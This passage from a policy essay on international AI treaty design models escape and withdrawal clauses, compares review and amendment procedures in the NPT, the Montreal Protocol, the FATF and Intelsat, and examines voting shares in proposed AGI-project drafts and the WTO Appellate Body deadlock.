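P is what a government expects from a year of cooperation, N is what it expects from a year without it, and d is the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. If d is 0.9 and P exceeds N by 2 points, the right-hand side, which is the value of future cooperation, is 18 points. A single shock that makes a breach worth 20 points can therefore destroy an agreement that benefits both countries.

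An escape clause gives the government a third choice. It may break the rule for one year if it publicly accepts a penalty, k, after which cooperation resumes. In trade, the penalty is usually compensation to the countries it has harmed or equal restrictions on its own exports. The government's decision also depends on K, the largest penalty it would accept to preserve the agreement. If both k and the gain from a breach are above K, it breaks the agreement permanently. Otherwise, it follows the rule when the gain is smaller than k and uses the escape clause when the gain is larger.

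In a hypothetical case, K is 10, and ten years include seven quiet years, two difficult years and one crisis year. A government would gain 1 point from a breach in a quiet year, 6 in a difficult year and 15 in the crisis year.

| Cost of escaping | Quiet year (gain 1) | Difficult year (gain 6) | Crisis (gain 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| **4** | Complies | Escapes | Escapes |
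| **8** | Complies | Complies | Escapes |
| **12** | Complies | Complies | Breaks the agreement |

At a cost of 0.5, everyone escapes every year, so the agreement restrains no one. (The example ignores that K would also fall, because the agreement would be worth less to its members.) At a cost of 8, the government complies in nine years out of ten. In the crisis it escapes, because it gains 15, pays 8 and keeps an agreement worth 10. That totals 17, more than the 15 it would get by breaking the agreement. At a cost of 12, the total is only 13, so it breaks the agreement instead.

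If the penalty for using an escape clause is so heavy that no government would accept it, the agreement might as well not have the clause. A government that foresees a crisis might then refuse to sign. Rosendorff and Milner think that many trade agreements would have been politically impossible without some form of escape.

Trade practice fits the model fairly well. The main American escape clause, which has a high legal threshold, was invoked in 92 cases between 1975 and 1990, and 13 industries received protection. Antidumping duties are an easier way to get similar relief, because a government can impose them on goods it considers unfairly cheap and doesn't have to compensate anyone. Governments around the world used them more than 2,000 times between 1970 and 2001. The two figures cover different countries and periods, so the comparison is only illustrative.

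The crisis column matters most for AI. When the gain from a breach is larger than K, the government won't comply, however easy or hard it is to escape. It escapes if that is easy enough and otherwise breaks the agreement. Negotiators who want it to comply even in a crisis have to make the breach less rewarding or the agreement more valuable.

### What treaties and withdrawals show

States like to have a way out of treaties. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) analyses a large sample of treaties, of which 70% have a withdrawal clause and 19% have an escape clause. Only 13 agreements, around 6%, have neither clause and no limit on their duration. These figures reflect what negotiators choose, but they don't measure whether the clauses made the treaties work better, and they exclude treaties that governments failed to conclude.

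A more direct test is whether exit terms affect states' decisions to sign. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, sorted 619 environmental treaties by the notice a departing state must give. About 34% required exactly 12 months, just over a quarter required less, around 2% required more, and the remaining 36% set no notice period.

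States were less likely to sign environmental treaties that were easier to leave. Compared with treaties that required exactly 12 months' notice of withdrawal, the odds that a state would sign between 2004 and 2014 were about a sixth as high for treaties that required less notice and over ten times higher for those that required more. The likely reason is that each state is tempted to let others bear the cost of protecting the environment, so it wants assurance that its partners cannot leave suddenly. The same temptation exists in arms control and would exist in an AI treaty.

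The result for long notice periods is fragile because it rests on only about 12 treaties (2 per cent of 619). The effect was also reversed in the data for 1994 to 2004, when states were less likely to sign treaties with long notice periods. An earlier study of 86 agreements by Koremenos and Allison Nau gives the result some indirect support. According to Peacock and colleagues, that study found longer notice periods in agreements whose members had stronger reasons to break their promises.

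The environmental data give more support to flexibility inside a treaty. Peacock and colleagues gave each agreement a score from 0 to 3 for features such as exceptions, reservations and procedures for changing the text. Each extra point roughly doubled the odds that a state would sign. Provisions for sanctions reduced the odds by about 85%, which is discouraging for an AI treaty that needs strong enforcement. A treaty that is flexible for its members but slow to leave would fit these results better than one with rigid rules and a quick exit.

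States withdraw from international organisations less often than news reports suggest. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. Governments carried out about 10% of their threats to leave, and about half of the states that left later returned. Helfer found more exits, 1,547 between 1945 and 2004, because he counted departures from all multilateral treaties registered with the UN, most of which have no organisation attached.

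Governments often use withdrawal to bargain. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. It won lower costs and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. States are more likely to leave when they disagree with most other members or when their power is declining. A declining state has a reason to press its demands before its position gets worse. In an AI treaty, a country that saw its lead shrinking might threaten to leave unless the others agreed to a higher training limit.

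Tough enforcement does not seem to drive members away. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals from it, although other political scientists argue that authority does matter. If there is no link, governments could give an AI inspectorate strong powers without making departures more likely. But states that dislike strong enforcement may never join, and the figures on signatures suggest that many stay out.

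The data on withdrawals are an imperfect guide to AI agreements. They cover only organisations with at least three member states, which excludes a treaty between just the United States and China. They also end before January 2026, when the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, though only a handful of those are formal organisations of states. Most importantly, a country could gain more from a temporary absence if the agreement covered AI. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, and returned twice. UNESCO lost money and influence, but the United States gained no permanent advantage over it. A country that spent the same years training AI without limits might return with models that nobody else had.

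### When a lead cannot be reversed

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government hesitates to break an agreement because the others can punish it in every year that follows. Suppose that a country which trains freely for one year has an 80% chance of gaining a lead that no later response can overcome. Punishment then matters only in the other 20% of cases. In the invented example, K falls from 10 to 2, even before counting what the lead itself is worth. A difficult year, when a breach gains 6 points, would now end the agreement unless the government could escape by giving up 2 points or less. With so little to give up, it would escape in every difficult year.

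The risk of keeping to an agreement's limits after a rival leaves depends on how AI develops. Scher and colleagues expect that once AI can do AI research by itself, it may produce systems far beyond human ability within months or a few years. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if only the United States and China paused. A member that kept to the limits after its rival left would lose ground every month.

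One exit could quickly lead to another, as when Russia abandoned START II after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Japan, Germany and Italy all withdrew from the League of Nations in the 1930s, and Helfer notes that the memory of these withdrawals is one reason the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that one state's departure does not usually lead others to leave. Departures sometimes come in clusters, but mostly because of geopolitical turmoil or because one government leaves several organisations at once. They had earlier found, in data from 1945 onwards, that one departure made others more likely, so the question is not settled. The general pattern may also be a poor guide to AI. States that remain in an ordinary organisation can carry on with a more united membership, but a country that remained under a limit on AI training would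 fall further behind the one that left.

Who leaves also matters. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) casts doubt on a general link between withdrawals and the death of an organisation. But in a 2026 brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas warn that the exit of a founding member raises the risk. The United States and China would probably both be founders of an AI treaty.

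Chinese models trail American ones by only months, which gives some reason to doubt that a lead would be permanent. Finke assumes that this gap will stay about the same. Rivals can still respond to a lead that short, so the ordinary theory of flexibility would apply reasonably well. The objection becomes much stronger if automated research lets the leader improve faster than others can copy it. Governments would have to write the exit clause before they knew whether that would happen.

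### What happens if there is no exit

Omitting an exit clause does not stop a determined government from leaving. In the late 1940s and the 1950s, the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization, and Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia left UNESCO, although neither organisation's founding treaty allowed withdrawal. Indonesia left the UN in 1965. Helfer reports that all of them rejoined within a few years. The organisations treated them as members who had temporarily stopped taking part, and the returning states often paid some of the dues they had missed.

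That convenient fiction worked because nothing irreversible had happened in the meantime. Still, these cases support the view that omitting an exit from a treaty may merely make departure unlawful rather than prevent it. Finke argues that a state is more likely to violate an AI agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty.

A secret violation is usually worse for the other parties than an open exit, because it gives them no warning. A government that withdraws has to announce it, and the others can use the notice period to negotiate or prepare. Helfer asks why any state would leave publicly if it could cheat in secret with little risk of discovery.

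A small calculation shows when it would. Suppose that a government gains 4 points by leaving openly and 10 by secretly building a head start, but loses 20 if inspectors catch it. Staying in the treaty and complying is worth 0. If p is the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, cheating is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p

Leaving openly is then better than cheating when p is above 20%, and complying is better than cheating when p is above 33%.

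| Chance of detection | Treaty with an exit clause | Treaty without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 20%** | Cheats | Cheats |
| **20% to 33%** | Leaves openly | Cheats |
| **Above 33%** | Leaves openly | Complies |

The exit clause prevents cheating only in the middle row. If inspectors are very unlikely to catch a cheat, the clause makes no difference. If they are likely to catch one, the clause lets a government leave when it would otherwise have stayed. The thresholds depend on the invented payoffs, and the last column assumes that a government would lose more than it gained by openly defying the treaty, which may be untrue of a great power. But the example suggests that the argument that an exit clause prevents cheating gets weaker as inspections improve.

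Better inspections do not weaken in the same way the argument that governments are more willing to sign a treaty they can leave. They could even make a government more reluctant to sign a treaty with no exit, because it could not escape by cheating either. If the only alternative were no treaty, an exit would probably be worth accepting, unless the treaty lulled one side into stopping while the other prepared to leave.

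### Where the two sides disagree

Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. If every government believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its builders, none would see any gain in leaving the treaty, and an easy exit would do little harm. An easy exit becomes dangerous when one government decides it can control such a system. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so they have good reason to make leaving as hard as possible. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller will worry more about outdated limits holding back medicine and economic growth for decades.

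People who agree about the danger can still disagree about how quickly a departing country could gain a decisive lead. If it needed three years, a year's notice would give the others time to bargain, impose sanctions or restart their own programmes. If it needed three months, the treaty would depend on inspectors staying until the last day of the notice period, and the other members would need to be ready to resume training as soon as the period ended. A longer notice period would help only if the departing country waited it out.

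Confidence in detection can support either a hard exit or an easy one. If inspectors are likely to catch violations, a hard exit is easier to defend because cheating would be a poor alternative to complying. But good detection also makes an easy exit less risky, because other members would see preparations for a breakaway before the notice period ended. If detection is poor, the quality of inspections matters much more than the wording of the exit clause. Small training runs are easier to hide, so a treaty might reasonably set different exit rules for its limits on very large runs and on small ones.

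Both sides might accept a temporary escape if the government using it had to give up something substantial in return. For example, a government facing a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks could ask to train one defensive model above the limit. In return, it would admit its rivals' inspectors throughout the training run and give the other members the same access to the finished model. These conditions would reduce the gain from escaping as well as penalize it, which seems necessary when the temptation is very large, judging by the invented example. They would also spread a more capable model to more countries, so they would suit people who mainly fear a rival's lead better than those who fear the model itself.

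## Review by the participating states

A government that dislikes how an AI agreement works can try to change it instead of leaving, if the text regularly gives it the chance and it can win enough votes. Diplomats call this review, a word they use for three different tasks: checking a single decision, checking whether one member keeps the rules, and judging the institution itself.

An order to pause a training run needs an answer within days, from people who can read the test results. Finding out whether a country really supervises its developers takes months. To judge whether a council's voting rule still makes sense, the parties need several years of experience with it. A sensible division of the work would look roughly like this:

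| | One decision | One member's compliance | The institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reviews** | A panel or council that did not take the decision | Inspectors or officials from other states, then a council | All the parties |
| **Evidence** | The file behind the decision, such as test results | Inspections, records and interviews | Missed deadlines, blocked votes, changes in the technology |
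| **How often** | On request, within days | Continuously or in a fixed cycle | Every few years, or sooner if enough parties ask |
| **Power** | Confirm, change or cancel it | Demand corrections, publish a rating, impose penalties | Change the rules and votes, or replace the body |

Few treaties separate these tasks so clearly. The MIRI draft is weakest on reviewing individual decisions. Its article on disputes mainly covers complaints by one party against another, so it is unclear how France could contest the technical body's refusal to approve a French training run. The executive council reviews every "protective action", such as an attack on a data centre. But if the United States had carried out the attack, the American member could use the consensus rule to block any criticism.

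### The nuclear review conference of 2026

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review the whole treaty about every five years. Their conference has no investigators, so it relies on reports from governments and the IAEA. Delegates spend four weeks negotiating a final document. The rules allow them to adopt it by a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but in practice they adopt it only by consensus. A successful conference produces political promises, such as the 64-point action plan of 2010. No review conference has led to an amendment of the treaty.

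The 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, produced no document. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, concluded that there was no consensus and never put the eight-page draft forward, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). An important obstacle was a line declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on keeping the line. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

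Negotiators cut much of the substance of the review from the draft to get an agreement, but they still did not reach one. According to an AFP report in Geo.tv's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), they had removed references to Iran's "non-compliance", the concern about North Korea's nuclear programme, and a direct call on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

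The 2026 Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was the third in a row to end without a final document. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The parties last adopted a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

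Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that a single regional dispute caused the deadlock each time. He argues that the conferences should not focus on such disputes, even if they cannot ignore them. That is hard to do. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. A review that passed over such a large gap in inspections would have been hard to take seriously.

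The trouble comes from reviewing both the treaty and individual members' compliance in one document. The IAEA's board had already found Iran in breach of its obligations in 2025, but the conference then reopened the case, and Iran could help block the result there. An AI treaty could leave each member's compliance to a council and let the conference vote on its own conclusions one by one, so that a dispute over one country would not block the rest. A text adopted against the wishes of the United States or China would carry less weight with them, but it would at least record what most members thought was wrong.

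The failure had no direct legal effect. The treaty remains in force, and the IAEA's inspections do not depend on the conference. Experts AFP consulted thought the treaty had lost some legitimacy. A review is safer if its failure does not end the agreement. But the parties have now gone 16 years without agreeing on how to improve the treaty, and an AI agreement would probably need improvements sooner than that.

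### Ozone limits that change without ratification

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, reviews its limits much more effectively. The parties must reassess the limits against new evidence at least every four years. Three expert panels prepare that evidence, one on the atmosphere, one on the effects on health and the environment, and one on the technology and cost of substitutes. Governments consider the panels' advice and make the decisions at their yearly meeting.

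The parties can change the size or date of a cut in a listed chemical through what the protocol calls an adjustment. A party must propose it at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can decide by two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies governments, and it binds every party, even those that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it, because each state accepted the procedure when it joined. This procedure replaces the Vienna Convention's default rule on amendments.

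The parties used this power early. The 1987 text required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

Adding a new group of chemicals takes an amendment, which each state must ratify. In October 2016 the parties agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022. An AI treaty could also distinguish adjustments from amendments. Lowering a training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would be an adjustment, while adding a new kind of limit, such as one on the computation a finished model may use, would need an amendment.

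The protocol is also a good example of how to review single decisions. Industrial countries had to give up the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, but a government could request an exemption for farmers who had no substitute. It normally had to apply again for each year. An expert committee examined each request, and then all the parties decided. American exemptions fell from more than 9,000 tonnes for 2005 to about 235 tonnes for 2016. The technical body in the MIRI draft may exempt activities such as medical AI and self-driving cars from the training limits, but the draft sets no end date for exemptions. If developers had to apply every year, they would have to show that they still needed the exemption.

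Ozone was an easier problem than AI. Chemical companies found substitutes for CFCs fairly quickly and expected to make money from them. Nothing comparable can replace a frontier model, and the leading countries would lose the most from a lower limit. The double majority would also work differently if the United States and China were the only members of the group of frontier states, because a majority would then require both and each would have a veto again. The group would need at least three members, and probably more, for a majority to overrule either one.

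### Peer evaluation in the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force, one of the models for Trager's standards body, reviews countries one at a time. A team of officials from other countries, usually including regulators and prosecutors or police, studies the country's laws and visits for two or three weeks. The team rates the country on 40 recommendations and on 11 measures of how well its system works. The task force's members discuss the draft, and the final report is public. The latest round began in 2024 with a cycle of about six years, down from roughly ten.

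A single member's objection cannot keep a country with a bad report off the grey list. In February 2018 China and Saudi Arabia reportedly dropped their objections to listing Pakistan. Turkey still objected, but the listing went ahead. Turkey itself went on the list in 2021, although it is a member of the task force.

The evaluators have also criticised the strongest member, the United States. In 2016 they gave it the lowest possible rating for its rules on who really owns a company, because criminals could easily hide behind anonymous American firms. The rest of the report was good enough to keep it off the grey list. In January 2021 Congress passed a law to fix the problem, and the task force raised the rating in March 2024. A year later the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners, which removed most of the law's effect.

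It is hard to know how much the bad rating contributed to the law, since American prosecutors and campaigners had wanted such a law for years. The reversal shows a weakness of any long review cycle. A government could strengthen its AI regulator before the evaluators arrived and dismiss half the staff after they left. An AI standards body could reduce this problem by collecting a few figures every year, such as the number of qualified examiners and the number of incidents they investigated, and sending evaluators back early if those figures fell sharply.

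### How Intelsat replaced its own rules

The founders of Intelsat planned from the start to replace its rules. They wanted to build a global satellite network quickly, so in August 1964 they signed a provisional agreement and left the permanent one for later. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States got control of the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. In return, it promised to renegotiate later, when everyone expected its technological lead to be smaller.

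Comsat, the American company that represented the United States and managed the system, had 61% of the votes. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) let it carry ordinary decisions alone. On 14 listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and launches, it also needed the support of partners with at least 12.5 votes, such as Britain (8.4) and France (6.1) together. For several urgent matters in the first years, this requirement dropped to 8.5 votes if the members had not decided within 60 days. The partners could therefore delay such decisions but would have found it hard to block them permanently.

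The provisional agreement included a timetable for its replacement. The governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, in a report that represented all shades of opinion. The United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and the members were to aim for a new agreement in force by 1 January 1970. Whatever form the new agreement took, every member had to have a chance to help decide general policy.

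The committee reported on time, but governments did not settle the text until May 1971, and it took effect on 12 February 1973, more than three years late. The old rules stayed in force in the meantime, as Article XV of the provisional agreement required. This kept the satellites running under a clear authority, but the United States benefited from delay because it kept its majority for as long as the talks lasted.

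The permanent rules, set out in the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), considerably reduced American power. No member of the new board of governors could cast more than 40% of the votes, and each state had one vote in an assembly that would normally meet every two years. Board decisions on matters of substance needed the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors (22 on a board of 25), however few votes they held. With 40% of the votes, the United States could block the first kind of majority alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second.

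The United States could have blocked the new agreement, which needed the approval of two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the shares under the old one, because the American share could not fall below half. It probably accepted because it had already made the decisions it cared about most. Forethought warns that this might not happen with AI, because if American dominance grew over time, the United States would have less reason to give up later influence in exchange for a quick start.

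The draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" is also provisional. Permanent arrangements would follow within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But the draft names nobody to prepare proposals or call a conference, and it has no rule for a missed deadline. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had been developed, but the draft does not specify who would appoint its members. If the appointment counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could make it alone.

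The timing is a more serious weakness. If automated AI research moves as fast as Scher and colleagues expect, a review five years after AGI might come after the project had made its most important decisions. A safer design would set the deadline a fixed number of years after the project's founding and add a default that penalizes delay. For example, the largest member's vote could fall to 40% if no permanent agreement was in force by then.

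### Who can amend the AI drafts

The treaty text published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes technical rules easy to change and the main text very hard to change. Under Article III, the 15-member council tries for 24 hours to agree on a technical change and then votes. Ten members make a quorum and a majority of those voting is enough, so as few as six countries could lower the limit on AI training. No country has a veto. All the parties meet at least once a year and can revise the treaty's annexes if the council recommends it.

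For the main text, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIV* requires a third of the parties to support an amendment before they can formally consider it. Every party must then accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, silence counts as consent, and the change goes through unless a party rejects it within 90 days. This helps with governments that are slow to answer, but it does nothing about one that objects. Suppose that a treaty has 100 parties, and that each has a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that none objects is

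0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

With 190 parties it falls to about 15%. A government could also use its objection to extract a concession on something unrelated.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar 90-day rule, but applies it only to administrative and technical changes. If a state objects, the conference of all members can still approve the change by a two-thirds vote. The convention's members used their procedure for technical changes after a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 with a type of nerve agent missing from the convention's lists. They agreed in November 2019 to add it, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That is quick for a treaty with more than 190 members, but much too slow for updating a training limit.

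The drafts differ mainly in which changes they make easy:

| | If Anyone Builds It | MIRI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changing a training limit** | Majority of the council | A proposal that neither the United States nor China vetoes | Apparently a simple majority of votes |
| **Amending the main text** | No party objects | The United States and China agree | Two-thirds of votes |
| **Full review** | Every three years | Every three years | Once, after AGI or by 2045 |

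MIRI's later draft leaves both kinds of change to the two initial council members, the United States and China, whereas the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* lets any small state block an amendment. MIRI's version would adapt quickly, but only while the two countries were on good terms. The other treaty could keep tightening its limits during a dispute between them, but either country might refuse to join because six other states could restrict its companies.

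Neither draft would make it easy to reform a council that no longer worked. In the book's treaty, every party must consent to a change in the voting procedures, even parties that benefit from the flawed procedures. In the MIRI draft, both council members would have to agree to limit their own power.

The review conference in the MIRI draft has little power of its own. The executive council calls it and must invite all the parties, but the draft gives the conference no vote on amendments and does not require the council to respond to its findings. Scher and colleagues point to older treaties that adapted without formal amendment. For example, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention used their conferences to agree on voluntary exchanges of information. But a voluntary measure would be a poor way to tighten a training limit that one country wanted to keep loose.

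The parties outside the council would also have less evidence than the two countries whose work they were reviewing. Those two receive everything, while the others may get a summary of the technical body's tests on new models. The director-general may release more if that could reduce the risk of human extinction. A French or Indian delegation could therefore arrive at the conference without knowing how many inspections had failed or why. The ozone panels publish their assessments, and an AI treaty could require a yearly public report on inspections, refusals and overdue decisions that leaves out the technical secrets.

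### Whether three years is too long

Scher and colleagues chose three years instead of the usual five because AI changes quickly, and they admit that the interval may need to be shorter. The answer depends on what the parties are reviewing. At the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite, an unchanged limit on computation loosens by this much between reviews:

| Time between reviews | Effective loosening of the limit |
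|---|---|
| **1 month** | 1.1 times |
| **3 months** | 1.3 times |
| **6 months** | 1.7 times |
| **1 year** | 3 times |
| **3 years** | 27 times |
| **5 years** | 243 times |

The parties would have to review the limit about every seven and a half months to keep it from loosening by more than a factor of two. Even the ozone procedure would be too slow without changes, since a proposal needs about a year to take effect. The estimate is probably too high for the MIRI treaty, which also restricts research on algorithms, and better suits an agreement that limits only training.

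Both treaty drafts allow their technical bodies to propose new limits at any time, without waiting for the conference. The conference meets every three years to judge whether the treaty still regulates the right things, but what needs regulating can also change quickly. If a treaty had taken effect in January 2023, its first review would have come in January 2026. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first version of o1, which gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning after the first stage of training. A treaty that counted only the first stage would have left out this later training for more than a year before the review.

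More frequent conferences might not be better. The nuclear conference occupied diplomats from 130 countries for four weeks, after several rounds of preparatory meetings. A yearly conference on that scale would leave little time to test one change before arguing about the next, and governments might start sending junior officials. Small countries with few AI specialists would find it hardest to keep up.

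Intelsat's permanent agreement handled this better. Its assembly met every two years, but any member could call an extra meeting if a third of the members supported the request. An AI treaty could keep the three-year interval and add a similar right, or require a conference automatically after certain events, such as a long deadlock in the council. The treaty's technical body could review the limits every six months and publish its reasons even when it recommended no change.

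### Counting the votes in Intelsat for AGI

In an "Intelsat for AGI", votes would depend on ownership. The United States would hold 52%, the eight other founders together 15%, and countries in good standing 10%, with the remaining 23% for sale. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amending the treaty, enforcing its rules and choosing the company that develops the models.

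If other countries bought the whole 23%, the United States and the eight other founders would together have 52 + 15 = 67%, just over two-thirds. The margin is so narrow that if the eight had equal shares of almost 1.9% each and one of them refused, the rest would have about 65% and would need support from other countries.

The calculation changes if companies buy shares, because their shares carry no votes. Forethought does not specify whether the two-thirds applies to all shares or only to those with votes. If only voting shares count and companies buy the whole 23%, the American share becomes

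52 / (100 − 23) = 52 / 77 ≈ 67.5%.

The United States could then make every major decision alone.

| Who holds the 23% | Shares with votes | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Countries hold all of it** | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| **Companies hold half** | 88.5 | 58.8% | 75.7% |
| **Companies hold 22%, countries 1%** | 78 | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| **Companies hold all of it** | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |

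The project would sell the shares in stages, so the United States would start with more than two-thirds of the votes. Before the first sale only 77 points would exist, which would give it 67.5%, and it would keep at least two-thirds until other countries had bought more than one point. It could therefore choose the developer and set the first rules for the models before anyone could outvote it. Once all 23 remaining points were sold, it would hold two-thirds alone only if companies owned at least 22 of them, which may seem unlikely. If the 10% for countries in good standing carried no votes either, companies would need to own only 12.

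If the two-thirds requirement applied to all shares, including those without votes, the United States would always need support from other countries with at least 14.7 points. One sentence in the treaty could specify which method applies.

In MacAskill's main text, major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, a safeguard the draft treaty omits. With nine founders that means six, so the United States would have to persuade five others, however many shares companies bought. The omission may be an oversight, since MacAskill presents the plan as unfinished, but it removes the rule that most clearly prevents one country from controlling the project.

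The founders' rule makes it harder for the United States to act alone, but the other members still could not hold it to account. They would have at most 48% of the votes, and they need two-thirds to enforce the rules or amend the treaty. If the United States secretly trained its own model outside the project, its vote would be enough to block any penalty.

A member could lose its vote in cases about its own conduct, as happens when the chemical weapons council considers stopping a challenge inspection. If the United States lost its vote and countries had bought the whole 23%, 48 voting points would remain and a decision would take 32. The other founders have only 15, so they would need wide support. If companies held the 23%, only 25 points would remain, and the founders would need just under two points beyond their own 15. Another solution would be to follow Intelsat's permanent rules, under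 which all the governors except three could overrule even the largest shareholder. The United States accepted that rule for satellites in 1971, but it had less to lose then than it would with AI.

The other founders would have some power outside the voting rules. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that turn off the project's data centres, and decrypting the models would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Four of the nine could therefore block decryption of a model even if the United States had won the vote to release it. The switches are much cruder, since a government that wanted to question a single American decision would have to threaten to shut down the whole project. It might hesitate to do so over anything less than an attempt to seize the project.

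## Fallback arrangements when the body stops working

The founders of an "Intelsat for AGI" would have mechanisms to fall back on if the voting went wrong, but most treaty bodies have nothing similar. Under the MIRI draft, a dispute over the budget or the next director-general could stop inspections even if nobody had withdrawn and no limit had changed. Negotiators need to decide in advance whether the limits on AI would then stay in force or lapse.

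### Limits that stay and limits that lapse

Governments accept a limit on AI training because inspectors check that their rivals keep to it too. Once inspections stop, a government that keeps to the limit has no good way to find out whether its rivals do. If the limits lapse when inspections stop, no government is bound by a rule that can't be checked, which might make cautious governments readier to sign. Countries that value the limits would also have a strong reason to keep the body staffed and funded.

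But a country that wanted to train without limits would have an equally strong reason to stop the body working, just as it could let a fixed-term treaty run out. Something like this happened in the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2026. Since 1998 its members had repeatedly agreed not to charge customs duties on software downloads, e-books and other electronic transmissions. *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reports that this promise lapsed on 30 March, after ministers meeting in Cameroon failed to reach consensus. The United States and the European Union had wanted to make it permanent, while developing countries worried about lost revenue. Governments that wanted to be free to charge duties could end the promise without a majority, simply by withholding their agreement.

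Keeping the limits in force removes this temptation, but countries with weak AI companies then benefit from deadlock. A country that is already cheating benefits even more, because its rival is still bound by the limits and the inspectors who might have caught it have stopped working.

The MIRI draft mostly keeps its limits in place when the body stops working. If the council cannot agree on a change, the old figure stands, which Scher and colleagues see as protection against short-term pressure to loosen the rules. Only emergency changes lapse, after 30 days. However, the draft may block more than Scher and colleagues intended, because it requires permission for so many activities. Inspectors must approve any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips. If nobody were left to give approval, a hospital could not lawfully move its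 AI chips to a new building.

Keeping the limits on large training runs still seems the safer default, as it does when a treaty expires, but it works only if something else can take over part of the checking within days. The fallback should also be unpleasant for both leading countries, since a country that benefited from it would have little reason to end the deadlock.

### How the WTO lost its appeals body

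A government that loses a trade dispute before a WTO panel may appeal. Pelc (2024), in *Institutional innovation in response to backlash*, traces this right to the negotiations that created the WTO. The United States pushed to end a losing government's power to block a ruling, and Canada, the European Union and Japan then asked for an appeals body as a safeguard against bad rulings. The United States accepted it on the understanding that governments would appeal only in extraordinary cases, but losing governments were soon appealing most rulings.

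American officials came to believe that the Appellate Body was creating new obligations instead of clarifying existing ones, and was taking too long. In 2016, under President Obama, the United States refused a second term for the South Korean member. It then blocked every later appointment under Presidents Trump and Biden, which it could do alone because appointments require consensus. The body should have seven members and needs three to hear a case, but on 11 December 2019 it had only one.

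The United States has continued to block appointments ever since, repeatedly refusing a proposal by a group of 130 members to start filling the vacancies. McLoone (2026), in *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, dates the hundredth refusal to 25 September 2026.

The WTO had no rule for an appeals body without judges. A losing government can still appeal, and a ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so an appeal that nobody can hear blocks the ruling indefinitely. Trade officials call this appealing "into the void". The director of the WTO's legal division counted 25 such appeals by September 2026, four of them in the previous year, according to Mail & Guardian.

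The United States, which created the vacancies, lodged eight of the 18 appeals into the void that Pelc counted. Early in 2026 it appealed against a panel report on tax credits, according to *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, published by SUFE, a Shanghai university that republishes WTO news.

The trade rules stayed in force throughout. A government could still bring a complaint and win before a panel, but the losing government could appeal and then ignore the result. An AI treaty could have a similar problem if its limits stayed in force after its inspectors stopped working. The limits would still be legally binding, but a rival could decide for itself whether to follow them.

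### What the substitute rescued

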